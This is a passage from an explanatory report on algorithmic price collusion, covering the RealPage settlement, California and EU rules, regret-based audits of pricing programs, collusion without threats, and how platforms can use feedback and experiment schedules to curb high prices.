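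- When the software recommends a rent, it may use public data and the landlord's own confidential data, but not competitors' confidential data, with narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- If a property has too little history of its own, the software may not fill the gap with the same substitute data or demand curve that it uses for a competing owner's property.
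- Any limits on rent changes must be the same for increases and decreases, and each landlord must choose its own.

The ban on common demand curves comes closest to addressing learning errors, since landlords with the same wrong curve make the same mistake. But the settlement would not stop two landlords from each running a learning program on their own data and ending up with high rents.

Nine states are still suing RealPage. The company argued that the federal settlement made their claims moot, but the court refused to dismiss them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). In the District of Columbia's separate case, a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. A federal court has approved a settlement of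 nearly $360 million with renters, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing.

US courts may let a lawsuit proceed without direct evidence of an agreement. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City hotels that used a common pricing platform. The court found it sufficient to allege that the hotels gave the platform current confidential data, knew that their competitors did the same, and nearly always followed its recommendations (Morrison Foerster, *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up*, 2026). The plaintiffs still have to prove these allegations.

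California's new law, in force since January 2026, also targets shared software. It prohibits both using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade and coercing others to adopt the prices such an algorithm recommends. BillTrack50 (2025) summarises the definition as a method used by several parties that draws on competitors' data. Two sellers who bought the same learning program, but each let it learn only from their own sales, would therefore fall outside the definition, even if the program's experiments were synchronised. Paul, Weiss' *California restricts use of common pricing algorithms* notes that firms' own proprietary tools are unaffected.

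The law also makes it easier to start a case, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. They must still prove an agreement if the offence requires one. Legislators dropped an earlier draft's ban on algorithms that use competitors' confidential data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California clarifies antitrust pleading standard* (2025). New York's law on pricing algorithms covers only residential rents.

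European law has a possible route to independent learners. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, and several firms can hold such a position together. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), adopted on 3 September, confirm that this can result from tacit coordination without any agreement. The Commission notes that it has rarely used Article 102 this way, but expects that algorithms may lead to more such findings. It would consider four factors:

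1. whether the firms can reach a common understanding of how to coordinate
2. whether they can monitor each other
3. whether a credible deterrent keeps them from deviating
4. whether outside competitors or powerful customers could undermine the coordination

Programs that store rivals' prices and punish price cuts could satisfy the second and third conditions. The Commission would not have to show that the programs had ever retaliated, and the prospect of a return to normal competition can be a sufficient deterrent. Plain epsilon-greedy programs receive data only on their own profits, so they would probably fail the monitoring condition.

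Joint dominance is also legal unless the firms abuse it. High prices would have to count as an exploitative abuse, but the guidelines cover only exclusionary abuses, which keep competitors out. The Commission's principles for establishing dominance apply to both types of abuse, but the guidelines do not set out when a high price becomes abusive.

| Rule | Shared software or data | Independent programs that punish price cuts | Independent programs that cannot punish |
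|---|---|---|---|
| US Sherman Act, Section 1 | Yes, with an agreement | No | No |
| Proposed federal RealPage settlement | RealPage's products only | No | No |
| California's algorithm provisions | Yes, with a conspiracy or coercion | No | No |
| EU Article 102 | Possibly | Possibly | Unlikely |

### Auditing a seller's regret

Hartline and his co-authors propose a test that requires neither an agreement nor access to a program's code. It measures regret, the profit a firm lost compared with the best alternative in hindsight, assuming that its rivals' prices would have stayed the same. There are two versions:

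- External regret compares the firm's actual profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout.
- Calibrated regret allows a different replacement for each price the firm charged. If u_t(p) is the profit that price p would have earned in period t, and σ is a rule that replaces each price with another, calibrated regret over T periods is the largest possible value of (1/T) Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)].

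Suppose that sales in the earlier duopoly are 2.5 − p + 0.4r on busy days and 1.5 − p + 0.4r on quiet days. Over two busy and two quiet days, both firms charge 2.00 when it is busy and 1.00 when it is quiet. An auditor who knew the demand curves could calculate what one of the firms would have earned at other prices:

| Price | Profit on a busy day | Profit on a quiet day | Average over the four days |
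|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.300 | 0.900 | 1.600 |
| 1.25 | 2.563 | 0.813 | 1.688 |
| 1.50 | 2.700 | 0.600 | 1.650 |
| 1.75 | 2.713 | 0.263 | 1.488 |
| 2.00 | 2.600 | 0 | 1.300 |

The firm earned 2.600 on busy days and 0.900 on quiet days, an average of 1.750. The best single price would have averaged 1.688, so the firm's external regret is negative (1.688 − 1.750 = −0.062). But if it had charged 1.75 whenever it charged 2.00, it would have averaged 1.806. Its calibrated regret is therefore positive (1.806 − 1.750 = 0.056), which means its busy-day price was too high. The comparison is fair because the firm charged different prices on the two kinds of day, so it could tell them apart.

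External regret can also fail as a test when firms have no such information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, construct a market in which one seller steers a mean-based rival towards high prices. Both sellers earn more than they would in competition, yet each one's external regret still tends to zero.

#### What the audit would catch

Calibrated regret can detect high prices whatever their cause. The regret of a firm in the original duopoly, where demand does not vary, would be:

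| Firm's behaviour | Regret per period |
|---|---|
| Charges the Nash price, but experiments with random prices from 0.5 to 2.5 (ε = 0.1) | 0.034 |
| Charges 1.786 because of correlated experiments (λ = 0.5) | 0.032 |
| Is coupled with its rival, with two possible prices (ε = 0.1) | 0.15 |
| Charges the monopoly price because its rival would punish a cut | 0.174 |

The first two firms have almost the same regret, although one prices competitively and the other charges well above the Nash price. A regret threshold high enough to allow ordinary experiments could therefore miss biased demand estimates. Hartline and colleagues define non-collusion as regret that falls to zero over time. This standard eventually separates the two cases, but a competitive seller with a constant ε would never meet it. Firms might respond by experimenting less over time, which can itself leave oblivious firms with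 high prices.

The last firm in the table may be maximising its long-run profit, but it fails the audit because the audit ignores how its rival would react to a price cut. The audit therefore comes close to ordering firms to ignore their rivals' reactions, which Breyer thought courts could not do. Hartline and his co-authors answer that existing algorithms let a firm achieve low calibrated regret whatever its rivals do, so a regulator can reasonably require it.

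#### Missing data and unknown costs

In practice, an auditor does not see what a firm would have earned at other prices. In the 2024 version of the audit, firms record the probability with which they chose each price, and the auditor uses those probabilities to reweight the observed sales, much as Exp3 does. This requires every price to have a positive probability. An epsilon-greedy program satisfies this, but the data accumulate slowly. With 51 prices and ε = 0.1, it tries each non-greedy price about once in 510 periods, or about every three weeks if it sets prices hourly.

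The 2025 version also works for firms that never charge some prices. The auditor assumes the highest regret consistent with the data. Since customers do not buy more when the price rises, sales at a price the firm never charged cannot exceed sales at the nearest lower price it did charge. A firm that never charges low prices may therefore fail the audit, because it cannot show that those prices would have been unprofitable.

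Unknown costs are a more serious problem. The auditor accepts a firm's prices if they would be close to optimal for any cost within a plausible range. In the duopoly, the monopoly price of 2.083 would be a best response for both firms if each had a unit cost of 0.833 instead of zero. Even if the auditor capped plausible costs at 0.2, both firms could charge 1.688, a quarter of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. Hartline and colleagues found in simulations that Q-learners charging high prices could pass the audit when the permitted range of costs was wide. They suggest that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in each industry, which would make the audit less automatic.

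### High prices without a threat

Prices can still be high if only one firm has low regret. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market in which one firm commits to a no-regret algorithm, whose external regret tends to zero, and a second firm then looks for a profitable way to price against it. The paper proves that both firms earn a substantial share of monopoly revenue if the second earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random.

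The second firm does not need to react to the first firm's prices at all. Suppose that the cheaper seller serves all customers, who buy one unit in total at any price up to 1. Costs are zero and prices move in steps of 0.01. The second firm charges 0.50 in 40% of periods and 1.00 in the other 60%, at random. The first firm can choose between two main responses:

- Charge 0.49, win every customer and earn 0.49.
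- Charge 0.99, win only when the second firm charges 1.00, and earn an average of 0.594.

The first firm's program learns to charge 0.99. The second firm then wins in 40% of periods with its price of 0.50 and earns 0.20 on average. Customers pay 0.794 on average, while the competitive price is close to zero. An epsilon-greedy program with sample averages would learn the same price, because the second firm's behaviour is fixed.

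If the second firm always charged 0.98, it would earn more at first, but the first firm would soon learn to undercut it. The first firm's program would respond the same way to any change that made 0.99 less profitable, though its reaction here could be called an implicit threat. The second firm's program does not respond to anything. A ban on algorithms that encode threats would therefore cover neither program.

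Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that such pairs can form a Nash equilibrium in the choice of algorithms. If the first firm's algorithm guarantees low calibrated regret, the second can use a fixed random pricing rule under which neither firm gains by changing its algorithm. High prices can therefore arise without threats or a failure to optimise.

The regret audit can still detect this arrangement if it covers both firms. The first firm would pass, but the second would fail by a wide margin, since it earned 0.20 when it could have earned 0.98 against the first firm's actual prices. An audit of only firms with learning programs could miss the arrangement, because a fixed random rule does not learn. The proof also assumes that the first firm keeps its algorithm while the second one optimises, and that the market has only two firms.

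### Forcing a price cut

A regulator with working copies of firms' programs could force one program to cut its price and see whether the other retaliates. If the other does not, prices may still be high because of learning bias, as with the traders that Tran and Yu tested. With coupled learners, the result depends on when the regulator runs the test. In the earlier example of coupling, one price cut lowered the rival's estimate for the high price by about 0.09. If the rival's two estimates are closer together than that, it switches to the low price, which looks like retaliation, and otherwise it keeps its price unchanged.

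Testing copies of a program has practical problems too. Hartline and colleagues point out that a regulator cannot try every input the program might receive, and that the program might behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's emissions software did. Reading the code is little help if the program is a neural network. The regret audit avoids these difficulties because it uses records from the real market, but regulators can apply it only after customers have paid the program's prices.

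### Feedback and experiments on platforms

A platform can try to prevent high prices without proving that anyone broke the law. Banchio and Mantegazza study strategy-proof mechanisms, such as second-price auctions, in which bidding one's true value is always optimal. They prove that coupling disappears if the platform gives bidding programs enough feedback to help them learn, and they characterise the minimum required.

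In a second-price auction for one item, a program needs to know only the highest rival bid, not who made it or what the other bids were. Suppose the item is worth 10 to a bidder whose program bids 4 and loses. If the platform reports only the loss, the program can update only its estimate for a bid of 4. If the platform also reports that the highest rival bid was 7, the program can calculate that every bid below 7 would have earned nothing and every bid above 7 would have earned 3. It can then update all its estimates at the same rate, which prevents coupling, but the platform cannot guarantee that bidders' programs will use the information.

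To do the same calculation, shops would need to know their rivals' prices and how many customers would have bought at each price. A platform can only estimate the number of customers. A platform that takes a percentage of sales revenue may also not want to help, because in the duopoly it earns about 7% more at the monopoly price than at the Nash price. An auction platform that receives the winning payments has a stronger interest in competition, because coupled bidders pay it less.

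#### Separating experiments

For firms that fit demand curves, a platform could reduce bias by assigning each seller's software a random time for price updates, so that experiments are less likely to coincide. Light and Wang cite a 2024 algorithm that goes further by prescribing a schedule of experiments that leads firms to the Nash price. It would be safer for a platform to set such a schedule than for competing sellers to do so, because sellers could create a legal problem by agreeing on when to change prices.

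Keeping sellers' price trials separate can make them negatively correlated. Suppose that each duopolist tries a higher price in 10% of periods, and the platform prevents their trials from coinciding. When one firm's price is high, the other's is then at its normal level. This makes λ −0.11, instead of zero as with independent trials, and prices settle at 1.520, slightly below the Nash price. The platform can avoid this by having sellers test increases and decreases equally often, so that separate trials are uncorrelated.

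Separating experiments would not cure spontaneous coupling, which arises even when programs experiment independently.

#### Disclosing rivals' prices

A platform could instead remove the omitted-price bias by showing sellers all their rivals' prices, provided that the sellers use this information. Showing only some of the prices may not help. In Light and Wang's market with one major seller, partial information pushed prices below the Nash level, but it can also push prices up.

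Suppose seller A's sales are 2.5 minus its own price plus 0.2 times the price of each of two rivals, B and C. All three experiment equally widely around the Nash price of 1.5625. A's experiments have a correlation of 0.4 with B's and −0.4 with C's, while B's and C's are uncorrelated. If A sees neither rival's price, the biases from B and C cancel out, so A estimates the slope of its demand correctly and charges the Nash price. If the platform then reveals only C's price, A removes the bias from C but not from B. Its estimated slope changes from −1 to −0.905, and it raises its price to 1.64 even if its rivals do not change theirs.

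Full disclosure can also make tacit coordination easier. Programs with memory need information about rivals to detect and punish price cuts, and the European Commission treats market transparency as a condition that favors such coordination. Replacing the prices with a report of what each seller would have earned at other prices does not necessarily solve this, because in the duopoly a seller that knows its demand curve can work out its rival's exact price from a single figure in the report. Disclosure is therefore most useful where the main problem is biased estimates in sellers' programs, and riskiest where the programs can learn to retaliate.
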